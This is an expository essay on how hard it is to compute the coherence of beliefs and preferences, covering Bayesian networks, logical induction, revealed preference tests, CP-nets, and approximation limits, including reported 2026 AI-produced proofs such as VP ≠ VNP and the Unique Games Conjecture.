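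OpenAI's algorithm is a major result about linear programming, but it changes little about checking coherence, and it doesn't reduce the number of states. Éva Tardos had already shown in 1986 that when the coefficients are small whole numbers, the number of steps needn't depend on how many digits the other figures have. The commuter's equations meet this condition, since every unknown is either in a sum or absent from it, which makes each coefficient 1 or 0. OpenAI's algorithm extends Tardos's result to conditional beliefs, where the agent's figure becomes a coefficient. An 80 percent chance of a late train if it rains, for example, gives *x* = 0.8(*x* + *y*), where *x* is the probability of rain and a late train and *y* is the probability of rain and a train that isn't late.

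### Coherence by construction

An agent that calculates every answer from one stored model of the world doesn't have to check its degrees of belief for coherence, since they all come from the same distribution. The NP-completeness of PSAT is irrelevant to such an agent, because PSAT is the problem of checking whether probabilities from arbitrary sources are coherent.

The agent also doesn't need a full table. A Bayesian network, a kind of model that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, stores each proposition's probability given the few others that directly influence it. For 100 propositions with at most three direct influences each, this takes at most 800 numbers instead of 10³⁰. Any numbers between 0 and 1 give coherent degrees of belief, as long as the influences don't run in a circle.

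The commuter could store three numbers: a 60 percent chance of rain, an 80 percent chance of a late train if it rains, and a 55 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance of a late train is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.7, as before. The chance of both rain and a late train is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is inside the permitted range, as it would be for any choice of the three probabilities.

Representing beliefs in a Bayesian network is the strongest reply to the argument that large sets of beliefs can't be kept coherent. But an agent still has to calculate answers from the network, a task called inference, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

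This is because checking whether beliefs are consistent can be turned into calculating a probability. For any belief set, we can build a network in which a fair coin toss decides whether each basic proposition is true. The tosses determine whether each belief is true, and a final node is true if all the beliefs are. If the beliefs mention 100 propositions, the probability that the final node is true is the number of assignments of truth values that make all the beliefs true, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. This probability is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so an agent that could always calculate it quickly could also check consistency quickly. The exact probability also gives the number of such assignments, which seems to be harder to find than whether there is one. Complexity theorists call the class of such counting problems #P.

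Inference is fast for some networks, such as those where each proposition has few direct influences and no two propositions are connected by more than one path. An agent that uses only such networks can answer quickly, but it can't represent everything that might be relevant to a question.

### Approximate answers

An agent could settle for approximate answers. To estimate the chance of a late train, it can run the network forward 10,000 times, each time setting every proposition true or false at random with the probability the network gives it, conditional on the values already set. The fraction of runs in which the train is late will usually be within one percentage point of the exact probability, however large the network is.

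This method fails when the agent has learned something that was very unlikely in advance, because almost none of the runs match what it knows. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no method avoids this problem in general, because estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed margin below 50 percentage points is NP-hard.

One can show this by adding to the coin-tossing network an unrelated event that is far less likely than any single assignment of truth values. Suppose the agent learns that either all the beliefs are true or the unlikely event has happened. The probability that all the beliefs are true is then close to 1 if they are consistent, because the unlikely event is so improbable by comparison, and 0 if they are inconsistent. Even an estimate that is off by 49 percentage points distinguishes the two cases.

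Approximation can also make beliefs incoherent again. Suppose the commuter's model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.7 and "A and B" 0.3, and the commuter estimates each probability with a separate simulation. The estimates might be 0.61, 0.71 and 0.29. Each is within 0.01 of the correct value, but together they imply that P(A or B) is 1.03, so a bookmaker could again make a certain profit.

Using the same 10,000 runs for every question would prevent this. Each answer would be a share of those runs, so all the answers would come from one distribution and be coherent even where they were inaccurate. But if no run contained an earthquake, the commuter couldn't use these runs to estimate how late the train would be after one. New runs for that question could produce answers that conflict with the old ones.

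In the extreme case, an agent could imagine a single state of the world and be certain of it. It could then answer any question about its basic propositions quickly and without contradiction, but most of its answers might be wrong. Coherence alone can require very little computation, but it requires a lot when the answers must also take account of everything the agent knows.

### What VP ≠ VNP adds about exact answers

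In November 2026, AI systems proved a theorem that limits one way of calculating exact probabilities. Suppose several guests each choose a seat at random and independently, and there are as many seats as guests. The problem is to calculate the chance that they all choose different seats. With two guests, if the first chooses seat 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, the chance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

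With *n* guests, the sum has a term for each way of giving every guest a different seat. For 20 guests there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Mathematicians call this sum the permanent of the table of probabilities. If a particular half of the terms had minus signs, it would be the determinant, which a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is as hard to calculate exactly as any problem in #P.

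Valiant also asked how many operations it takes to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication. The calculation starts from the table's entries and fixed constants, and it can reuse earlier results. Such a calculation is called an algebraic circuit. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that polynomial-size circuits can calculate, and VNP contains exponentially long sums of such formulas. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial-size circuits can calculate it.

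Anthropic's proof shows that the circuits need at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial but are far below the best known upper bound, about 2ⁿ (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). If *c* were 1, the larger bound for 1,024 guests would be about 3 million operations, only three times the number of entries in the table.

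Many standard methods of exact inference add and multiply the entries of a network's tables. The theorem shows that no such method can answer the seating question exactly for every table in a polynomial number of operations. This was a conjecture until November.

The theorem is about algebraic circuits, which Fortnow explains could be much weaker than computers, since computers work on the individual bits of numbers. VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't imply that #P problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, or that P ≠ NP. The theorem also concerns only exact answers. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a randomised method in 2004 that estimates the permanent of any table without negative entries to within 1 percent, or any other chosen margin, in polynomial time.

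Exact counting does not always take exponential time either. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also counts solutions when each statement has a limited number of parts. But the algorithm is no more useful in practice for counting than for checking. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

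### Beliefs about mathematics

Coherence is especially demanding for beliefs about mathematics. A calculation would settle whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, so a coherent agent that knows the relevant mathematics must give that claim a probability of 0 or 1, even though someone with no idea of the answer would naturally say 10 percent. Corielli (1995), in *A note on the decidability of de Finetti's coherence*, points out that de Finetti's check requires knowing which combinations of truth values are possible, and that this can be impossible to know even for a simple, finite set of events.

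Coherence by construction is also impossible here, because no algorithm can compute a coherent probability for every statement of arithmetic while giving the usual axioms a probability of 1. If one could, a second algorithm could go through the statements in order, each time accepting either the statement or its denial, whichever was likely enough given those already accepted. The accepted statements would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such an algorithm.

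Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), proposed a weaker standard that an algorithm can meet. Each day their agent publishes prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements, while a separate program gradually proves theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It exploits the agent if, across the outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as an agent that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A logical inductor can therefore lose some money to such a trader, whereas de Finetti's standard rules out even one guaranteed loss.

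The proof that logical inductors exist shows how to build one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Each day, the agent combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader", limits how much each trader can lose, and sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. The calculation is far too slow for practical use.

In the limit, a logical inductor is coherent. The probability it assigns to each statement converges, and the limits form a single probability distribution. Provable statements approach 1, disprovable statements approach 0, and statements that the axioms don't settle approach values strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor can also learn patterns among provable statements before their proofs are found. If a fast program lists one provable statement a day, the probability the inductor assigns to each day's statement on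 that day approaches 1, even if the proofs are much too long to have been found by then.

On any particular day, however, its prices can be as incoherent as the commuter's. One could replace every price from the first million days with an arbitrary number, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. There is also no general way to calculate how long the prices will take to get close to their final values. An algorithm that could do this could also compute the final distribution, and no algorithm can compute a coherent distribution of this kind.

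But the standard does limit how long easily found conflicts can last. Suppose that on infinitely many days a fast program found conflicts like the commuter's among the inductor's prices, with a total size of at least 0.1. A trader could then bet against them each time at no risk and make unlimited profits. So for any one fast search method, the total size of the conflicts it finds must eventually shrink towards zero, even as the list of statements grows. The known algorithm achieves this by using far more computation each day than the traders do.

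## Theorems on preferences

Checking preferences for coherence is much easier than checking beliefs if the agent has listed all its comparisons, because a fast algorithm can find any cycle in the list. Checking becomes hard when there are too many options to list, as when each option combines many smaller choices.

### Finding a cycle in a list

Suppose a traveller has a preference between each pair of five cities: Athens, Bergen, Cork, Dublin and Essen. The traveller prefers Athens to all the others and all the others to Essen, but prefers Bergen to Cork, Cork to Dublin and Dublin to Bergen.

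To look for a cycle, we repeatedly remove a city that beats every other city still on the list. We remove Athens first. Each of the remaining four loses to at least one of the others, so we can't remove any of them, and there must be a cycle. To find it, we start at any of the four and keep moving to another of them that the traveller likes better. From Essen we might go to Bergen, then Dublin, then Cork, and then back to Bergen. If the preferences had fitted a ranking, we could have removed all five cities, and the order of removal would have been the ranking.

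This method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of comparisons, so 100 options require a few thousand steps. It also works if the agent has compared only some of the pairs, as long as we remove any option that no remaining option beats.

A conflict among beliefs can involve any number of them, but if an agent has a strict preference between every two options, any cycle of preferences implies a cycle of three options. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and a longer chain leads from C back to A. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. If A beats C, we can leave out B and get a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

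We can count the cyclic trios from each city's number of wins, without examining the trios themselves. A trio that fits a ranking has exactly one member that beats the other two, while a cyclic trio has none. Athens has four wins, so it beats both other members in six trios. Bergen, Cork and Dublin have two wins each, so each beats both other members in one trio. Essen has no wins. That accounts for nine of the ten trios, so one is cyclic. For listed preferences, measuring absolute incoherence in this sense takes little computation.

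### Preferences revealed by purchases

Economists often have a record of purchases instead of a list of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from such records. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it directly reveals a preference for the basket it bought. A chain of such purchases reveals a preference indirectly.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a test for cycles in these records. If a household has revealed a preference for one basket over a second, directly or through a chain of choices, it must not have bought the second when the first was cheaper.

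Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea $2 in the first week, and a household buys one packet of coffee and two of tea for $5. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys two packets of coffee and one of tea, again for $5. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only $4. The household has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

The test assumes that the household prefers more to less. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out, a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets could have made any purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, under this assumption, a record passes GARP exactly when some utility function explains it. A utility function gives each basket a score, and it explains the record if the household always bought a basket with the highest score among those it could afford.

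The standard way to test *n* purchases for GARP finds every indirect preference, which takes about *n*³ steps. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduce this to about *n*², or about a million steps instead of a billion for 1,000 purchases. They also prove that any test needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* steps. Their algorithm sorts purchases into groups within which a chain of revealed preferences leads from any purchase to any other. The record fails if, at the time of some purchase, another basket in the same group was strictly cheaper. Repairing a record that fails is harder than testing it. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, show that finding the fewest purchases to discard is NP-complete with three goods, though not with two.

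### Choices that need several rankings

Some choices fit no single ranking but still follow a pattern. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, retells a story about a diner who orders chicken when the only other option is steak tartare, but orders steak tartare when the menu also offers frog's legs. Frog's legs are difficult to prepare, so they suggest a skilled chef, whom the diner trusts with raw beef. The diner's orders fit two rankings, one for ordinary restaurants and one for good ones.

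One ranking per option is enough to explain any choices, because each ranking can put a different option first. The informative measure is therefore the smallest number of rankings that explains an agent's choices. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) proves that a single ranking is easy to find if one exists, but that deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is NP-complete.

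The proof turns the wedding problem into a problem about choices. The guests are the options, and each guest has a menu containing that guest, everyone that guest has quarrelled with, and a filler option that appears on no other menu. From each guest's menu, the agent picks that guest. If Ann and Ben have quarrelled, the agent picks Ann over Ben from Ann's menu and Ben over Ann from Ben's menu, so one ranking can't explain both choices. But if several guests are all on good terms, none of them appears on another's menu, so a ranking with all of them at the top explains the choices from all their menus. Three rankings therefore explain all the agent's choices exactly when three tables are enough for the guests.

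The wedding problem is easy with two tables, so this argument doesn't cover the case of two rankings. Demuynck uses a different argument to prove that this case is NP-complete too. The problem is easier relative to the size of the input if we know what the agent would choose from every possible menu, but 15 options already give more than 32,000 menus.

An agent may also apply several criteria in turn. Demuynck gives the example of an arbitrator choosing between A, B and C. Everyone is better off with C than with A, while A seems fairer than B and B seems fairer than C. The arbitrator first rejects any option that is worse for everyone than another on offer, then picks the fairest of the rest. Offered two options at a time, the arbitrator picks C over A, A over B and B over C, which is a cycle. Deciding whether a given number of successive criteria can explain an agent's choices is NP-complete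 for three or more criteria. If the agent can accept several options from a menu, the problem is NP-complete even for one criterion, since a criterion may leave some pairs unranked.

In these cases, the diner and the arbitrator can decide in moments, but the computation is hard for an observer. An observer who counts cycles will record the arbitrator as incoherent, and finding out whether a few orderly criteria explain an agent's apparent inconsistency can be NP-hard. Demuynck suggests integer programming, which can often solve such problems in practice.

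### Preferences over combinations

So far the options have been few enough to list. But a couple planning a wedding with 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible weddings, and about 550 billion pairs to compare. In general, *m* yes-or-no features give 2ᵐ outcomes. An agent can't store a separate preference for every pair, so it has to rely on general rules.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a set of such rules. For each feature, it gives the agent's preference between the feature's values when everything else stays the same, and this preference may depend on a few other features. Suppose the couple prefers an outdoor wedding to an indoor one, whatever the food. They prefer cold food if the wedding is outdoors and hot food if it is indoors. To compare two weddings, we look for a chain of improvements that each change one feature. These rules rank all four outcomes,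 because the couple can improve from indoors with cold food to indoors with hot food, then to outdoors with hot food, then to outdoors with cold food.

Other rules produce a cycle. Suppose the couple reasons as follows:

- If the wedding is outdoors, hot food is better because guests will be chilly.
- If the food is hot, indoors is better because it is near the kitchen.
- If the wedding is indoors, cold food is better because the room will be stuffy.
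- If the food is cold, outdoors is better because it will feel like a picnic.

Each rule is sensible, but following them leads the couple from an outdoor wedding with cold food through the other three outcomes and back again. This can happen because their preference for food depends on the venue and their preference for venue depends on the food. Without such circular dependence, the rules are always consistent, and the couple can find the best wedding by choosing its features in order, starting with those that don't depend on any others.

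Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, prove that testing a general CP-net for consistency is PSPACE-complete, as is determining whether its rules favour one given outcome over another. A chain of improvements can pass through exponentially many outcomes, but a search needs to remember only a few at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. They prove hardness by translating planning problems into CP-nets. In a planning problem, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and the translation turns each action into a change to the features. Neither CP-net problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, which would be even more surprising than P = NP.

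When no dependencies are circular, a fast algorithm can compare two outcomes if the features are yes-or-no and each depends on at most one other. With more complicated dependencies, the comparison is NP-hard even if none are circular. An agent can thus have coherent preferences and still be unable to work out which of two outcomes it prefers.

An agent can avoid that problem by calculating a score for each outcome and preferring outcomes with higher scores. Preferences based on scores can't form a cycle, and comparing two outcomes takes only two calculations. But the agent may still be unable to find the outcome with the highest score.

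### Why a tractable agent may judge decisions separately

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies agents that make many decisions under uncertainty. For example, an insurer may have to accept or reject contracts from *n* clients. The list of contracts grows in proportion to *n*, but there are 2ⁿ ways to answer them.

Camara assumes that the agent is rational in the sense common in economics. It has a continuous utility function, which scores outcomes, and from every menu it chooses an option with the highest expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. Camara also assumes that the agent's choices are tractable, meaning that some algorithm makes them in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. The remaining assumption about the agent is symmetry, meaning that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an insurer that values a dollar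 from one client as much as a dollar from another. The menus must include every choice between two gambles, and every case where the agent can make each decision independently of the others.

Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, the utility function of such an agent must be a sum with one term for each decision. The agent then behaves as if it made each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 percent of experimental subjects as narrow bracketers.

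This is a severe restriction. If the insurer cares only about its total profit, the utility function can be a sum of this kind only if it is linear. The insurer must then be indifferent between a guaranteed million dollars and a coin toss that pays two million or nothing, and it can't take account of the risk of bankruptcy.

Camara uses an example of fruit that spoils to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose someone likes all fruit equally but can eat only one piece before the rest goes bad. The person must choose whether apples will be delivered if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and then choose between heads and tails for pears, using the same coin flip. The best plan is to choose heads for one fruit and tails for the other, which guarantees a piece of fruit. But heads and tails are equally good for each fruit on its own, so a narrow bracketer, who makes each choice separately, may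 choose heads for both and get no fruit half the time.

With many fruits, this becomes an NP-hard problem about beliefs. A wheel replaces the coin, with one equal sector for each two-part statement, such as "A or B" or "not A, or C". Each proposition has its own fruit, and the person chooses between two delivery plans for it, one for "true" and one for "false". The "A is true" plan delivers in the sector for "A or B", and the "A is false" plan delivers in the sector for "not A, or C". Fruit arrives in a sector exactly when the chosen truth values make its statement true, so the person maximises the chance of having fruit by making as many statements true as possible. That is NP-hard, even though checking whether all the statements can be true together is easy. Camara shows how to build a similar menu for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

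Without symmetry, a tractable agent has more freedom. Someone choosing a home and many household goods can decide what to buy in each possible city, then compare the cities. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and it works when few decisions interact. Camara proved that rational, tractable agents can do little else. However, the proof assumes a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the algorithms of October 2026 refute that assumption.

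A weaker result still holds if NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, even with a polynomial amount of precomputed advice. Under that assumption, maximising expected utility is intractable when the interactions become dense quickly enough. Camara measures their density by the largest number of separate clusters of linked decisions in which every cluster interacts with every other. The result applies if this number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. If it grows only slightly faster than log *n*, the question is open again.

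### When incoherence is the price of a good result

An agent whose goal is intractable can still be coherent if it pursues a simpler one, but the results may be poor. Suppose an investor wants to maximise the average square root of total income, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The investor makes 98 decisions, and a 100-sided die determines the payoffs. Each decision is between a share that pays $1 if the die lands on a particular number from 1 to 98, different for each decision, and a share that pays $1 if it lands on 99 or 100.

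In each decision taken alone, the second kind of share is twice as good as the first. An investor who always takes it receives $98 on two rolls in a hundred and nothing otherwise, for an average score of about 0.2. The best plan takes it once and the first kind 97 times, which pays $1 on 99 of the 100 numbers and scores 0.99. Judging the decisions separately therefore achieves about a fifth of the best possible score. With 9,998 decisions and a 10,000-sided die, it achieves about a fiftieth.

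A greedy method does much better. It takes the decisions in order and chooses the best option given the choices already made, ignoring later decisions. In this example it finds the best plan. Camara proves that the greedy method always achieves at least half the best possible score when utility never falls as income rises and has diminishing returns. For many such utility functions, including the investor's, no method that is both tractable and rational in Camara's sense can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score as the number of decisions grows. This result depends on the assumption about precomputed advice, which the October algorithms don't affect.

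The greedy method doesn't maximise expected utility for any continuous utility function. Its choices may still reflect coherent preferences, because expected utility is a stricter standard than having a single ranking. Camara notes that the method's choices can reflect a ranking in which earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones.

But an agent can get better results by choosing incoherently. If it tries both methods on every menu and keeps the better result, it never does worse than it would with either method alone. Camara points out that its choices then violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. The agent can pick one option over another from one menu and do the reverse from a different menu, so no single ranking explains its choices.

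*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of this work, suggests that sophisticated agents may be especially likely to appear irrational, because narrow bracketing is so naive. This would mean incoherence can rise with capability. However, the theorems compare methods and don't predict how often a particular agent will contradict itself. More computing power also lets an agent find the exact optimum for larger menus, where it has no need to be incoherent.

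Camara's *Tractable Choice* addresses the objection that real menus are rarely as hard as the worst case. It gives the example of an algorithm that solves 99 percent of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining cases. This agent is tractable but not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the definition is at fault. The departure from rationality could be small, since this agent falls short on only 1 percent of problems.

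Even a single decision can be intractable if the agent has to interpret evidence first, so judging decisions separately doesn't always avoid the difficulty. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers cases such as a regulator who knows how a drug trial produces its result but hasn't been given the probability of each result for a safe and an unsafe drug. Unless one action is best in every state of the world, no polynomial-time method always chooses the best action, assuming that P differs from PP, a class of problems that includes deciding whether most assignments of truth values make a logical formula true. This holds even if the trial has only two possible results.

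### Records that an easy goal can explain

Shopping on a budget can also be an NP-hard problem. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) proves that if any utility function explains a record of purchases, so does one that an algorithm can maximise in polynomial time. The hardness of the general problem therefore doesn't imply that shoppers' purchases will be incoherent, and no record of purchases can show that a shopper is rational but must be solving intractable problems.

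For goods that come in any quantity, Afriat's work shows how to construct a utility function from a purchase record that passes GARP. The function has one linear formula for each purchase, and a basket's utility is the lowest value that any of the formulas gives it. Finding the best affordable basket is then a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

This result is compatible with Camara's because Echenique and colleagues ask what could explain a finite record of purchases, while Camara asks how an agent would choose from every possible menu, including menus of gambles. An algorithm can memorise the best choices for any finite list of menus, as Camara points out, so tractability restricts only how an agent's choices extend to new and larger menus.

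The two results also concern different goals, since the easy-to-maximize utility function that explains a shopper's record need not be what the shopper cares about. Suppose a shopper wants the healthiest diet for the money, and the value of each food depends on what else is in the basket. The shopper could follow a simple routine that passes GARP but gives a mediocre diet, or could try several methods each week, keep the best basket, and get a better diet but a record that fails. Echenique and colleagues' theorem applies only to records that pass, so it doesn't show that a shopper with a difficult goal will produce a passing record.

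## Theorems on repair and on coming close to coherence

An agent that finds a conflict must then decide what to change. It can always remove every conflict by giving up all its beliefs. Restoring coherence while giving up as little as possible is much harder, and can be NP-hard even when a fast algorithm can check for conflicts. An agent could settle for being nearly coherent, but for many problems there is a limit to how close a fast algorithm is guaranteed to get. Several of these limits depended on an unproved conjecture until October 2026.

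### Same or opposite

Suppose a committee holds a secret yes-or-no ballot, and a clerk believes that Ann and Ben voted the same way, that Ben and Cora voted the same way, and that Ann and Cora voted in opposite ways. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses a triangle like this to show how a team of AI agents can pass every pairwise check even though no single picture of the world fits all their beliefs.

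To check a larger set of such beliefs, we can draw each member as a point and each belief as a line labelled "same" or "opposite". We assume that Ann voted yes and follow the lines from her to work out how everyone else voted. We then check each remaining line against those votes. If every label matches, the beliefs are consistent. A single mismatch makes them inconsistent, because assuming that Ann voted no would only swap every vote and leave the mismatch in place. This takes linear time. If 5,000 lines connect 1,000 members, 999 lines determine the votes and the other 4,001 need one comparison each.

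Failed comparisons show that the beliefs are inconsistent, but changing every belief that fails can mean more changes than necessary. Suppose the clerk believes that every two of Ann, Ben, Cora and Dan voted in opposite ways, which makes six beliefs. If Ann voted yes, the three beliefs involving her imply that the others all voted no, so the three beliefs about pairs among Ben, Cora and Dan fail. Changing those three would restore consistency, but two changes are enough. If Ann and Ben voted yes and Cora and Dan voted no, only the beliefs about Ann and Ben and about Cora and Dan are wrong. With ten members, starting from Ann gives 36 failures, while the smallest repair changes 20 beliefs.

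Heng proves that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. When every label is "opposite", a division of the members into yes and no voters satisfies exactly the lines that run between the two groups. The smallest repair is therefore the total number of lines minus the largest number that can run between two groups. Finding that largest number is Max-Cut, the problem the wedding host faced with two tables. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's model of coherence, which sorts propositions into accepted and rejected, is NP-hard for the same reason. There are exceptions, such as when we can draw the lines on a sheet of paper without any crossing. A polynomial-time method then finds the smallest repair.

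Checking is easy here because the agent can assume every label is correct, so each vote determines the next. During repair, any label might be the one to change, which makes the problem hard.

This also makes it hard to measure how incoherent an agent is, if the measure is the smallest number of beliefs the agent would have to give up to become consistent. An observer can tell in linear time whether the clerk's beliefs are inconsistent, but has no fast general method for calculating how inconsistent they are.

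The fast check is still useful. Heng examined 45 public networks that link terms that have the same meaning in different catalogues, and 23 of them contained conflicts that no pairwise check could detect. In these conflicts, a chain of "same as" links joins two terms that one of the catalogues treats as distinct. AI agents that each saw only part of the information created such conflicts in 9 of 40 merges, and a check of the whole network removed all nine. These are counts of networks and merges with at least one conflict, not conflict rates per link.

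### The fewest reversals and the fewest rejected beliefs

Incoherent preferences are also easier to detect than to repair. A fast algorithm can find a cycle in a list of comparisons, but finding the fewest comparisons to reverse so that they all fit a ranking is NP-hard. This problem is called minimum feedback arc set, and Richard Karp included it in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard even if the agent has compared every pair of options.

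The fewest reversals needed to make preferences coherent can also differ greatly from the number of cyclic trios, which is easy to count. Suppose an agent's preferences fit a ranking of 100 options, except that the agent prefers the last option to the first. Each of the 98 options in between forms a cyclic trio with those two, but reversing the agent's preference for the last option over the first removes all 98 cycles.

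For beliefs, the corresponding task is to find the largest consistent part of a belief set. This is at least as hard as checking consistency, because a set is consistent exactly when its largest consistent part is the whole set. The task is NP-hard even for two-part statements and for Horn rules, whose consistency is easy to check. Purchase records with three goods are also easy to test for consistency but NP-hard to repair.

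The problem remains hard even when every conflict is listed in advance. Suppose a historian has collected statements from many chronicles and knows which pairs contradict each other. Finding the fewest statements to reject so that no contradictory pair remains is the Vertex Cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

But the historian can easily find a repair that rejects at most twice as many statements as necessary, by going through the contradictory pairs and rejecting both statements in a pair whenever neither has been rejected yet. No two pairs rejected this way share a statement, and any repair must reject at least one statement from each of them. So if this method rejects 200 statements, every repair rejects at least 100.

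### Three guarantees

The historian's method is an approximation algorithm, which is a fast method with a guarantee about how far its result can be from the best one. When the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible, the guarantee is usually stated as a fraction of the largest number that can be satisfied at once.

A three-part statement such as "A or B or not C" is false for only one of the eight combinations of truth values of its propositions. An agent that sets each proposition by coin toss therefore satisfies 7/8 of such statements on average. It can guarantee at least 7/8 by setting the propositions one at a time, each time choosing the value that would satisfy more statements on average if the remaining propositions were set by coin toss. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even if all the statements can be true together, so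 no fast method does appreciably better than guessing in the worst case.

For Max-Cut, coin tosses separate half of the "opposite" pairs on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method in 1995. Their algorithm places each committee member on the surface of a sphere, usually one with many dimensions, to maximize a score that rewards distance between "opposite" pairs. It then cuts the sphere in half at random, and the members on one side become the yes voters. If three members are all supposed to be opposites of one another, the algorithm spaces them evenly around a circle, and any cut through the centre separates two of the three pairs, the most possible.

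The score for a pair at angle θ is (1 − cos θ)/2, and a random cut separates the pair with probability θ/180°. This probability is at least 0.878 times the score. The total score is at least the maximum cut, because the algorithm could have put the yes voters of the best division at one pole and the no voters at the other. On average, the random cut therefore separates at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best division. The same guarantee holds when some labels are "same".

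For preferences, an agent needs almost no computation to find a ranking that agrees with at least half of its comparisons. It lists its options in any order and, if this ranking agrees with fewer than half of the comparisons, reverses it.

A method can satisfy a high fraction of the labels and still change many more than necessary. Suppose the best division of a committee fits 99 percent of the labels. Goemans and Williamson's method then guarantees a division that fits about 93.6 percent, so the clerk may change 6.4 percent of the labels when changing 1 percent would be enough. If the best division fits 99.99 percent, the method may change 64 times as many labels as necessary.

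### The Unique Games Conjecture and its proof

For decades nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee more than 0.878 of the maximum cut. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reports that researchers had proved, without relying on a conjecture, that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum (about 0.941) is NP-hard. They had no such proof for the range between 0.878 and 0.941.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap and many others. It concerns constraints on pairs of items, where the value of either item determines the value of the other. Suppose a wedding host has 100 numbered tables, and each request specifies the difference between two guests' table numbers, such as "Ben's table number should be 7 higher than Ann's", with table 1 following table 100. Once Ann has a table, only one table for Ben satisfies this request. The "same" and "opposite"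 labels are the case with two tables.

If all the requests are compatible, the host can seat one guest and then seat everyone else by following the requests. If even 1 percent of the requests are bad, this method can fail badly, because one bad request puts a guest at the wrong table, along with everyone whose seat depends on that guest's.

*Approximation Algorithms for Unique Games* (Trevisan, 2008) defines the value of such a problem as the fraction of constraints that the best solution satisfies. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with values close to 1 from those with values close to 0. For example, with enough tables, it would be NP-hard to tell whether some plan meets 99 percent of the requests or no plan meets more than 1 percent. If so, no fast method could guarantee meeting even 2 percent of the requests whenever some plan meets 99 percent, because we could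 then tell the two cases apart by checking whether the method had succeeded.

Many experts doubted the conjecture, partly because an algorithm by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer solves these problems in less than exponential time, though not in polynomial time. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version in the language Lean that a computer can check. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives a polynomial-time method for turning any list of three-part statements into a unique game. If the statements are consistent, some solution satisfies nearly all the game's constraints; if not, every solution violates nearly all of them. A fast method for telling the two kinds of game apart would therefore also be a fast test of consistency.

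*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) traces the proof to a new way of encoding answers. Its random errors rarely change an answer encoded as intended, but they disrupt other ways of passing the test. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

### Limits that no longer depend on a conjecture

Researchers had spent two decades proving that certain approximations are NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Those approximations are now known to be NP-hard without the conjecture, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve them unless P = NP.

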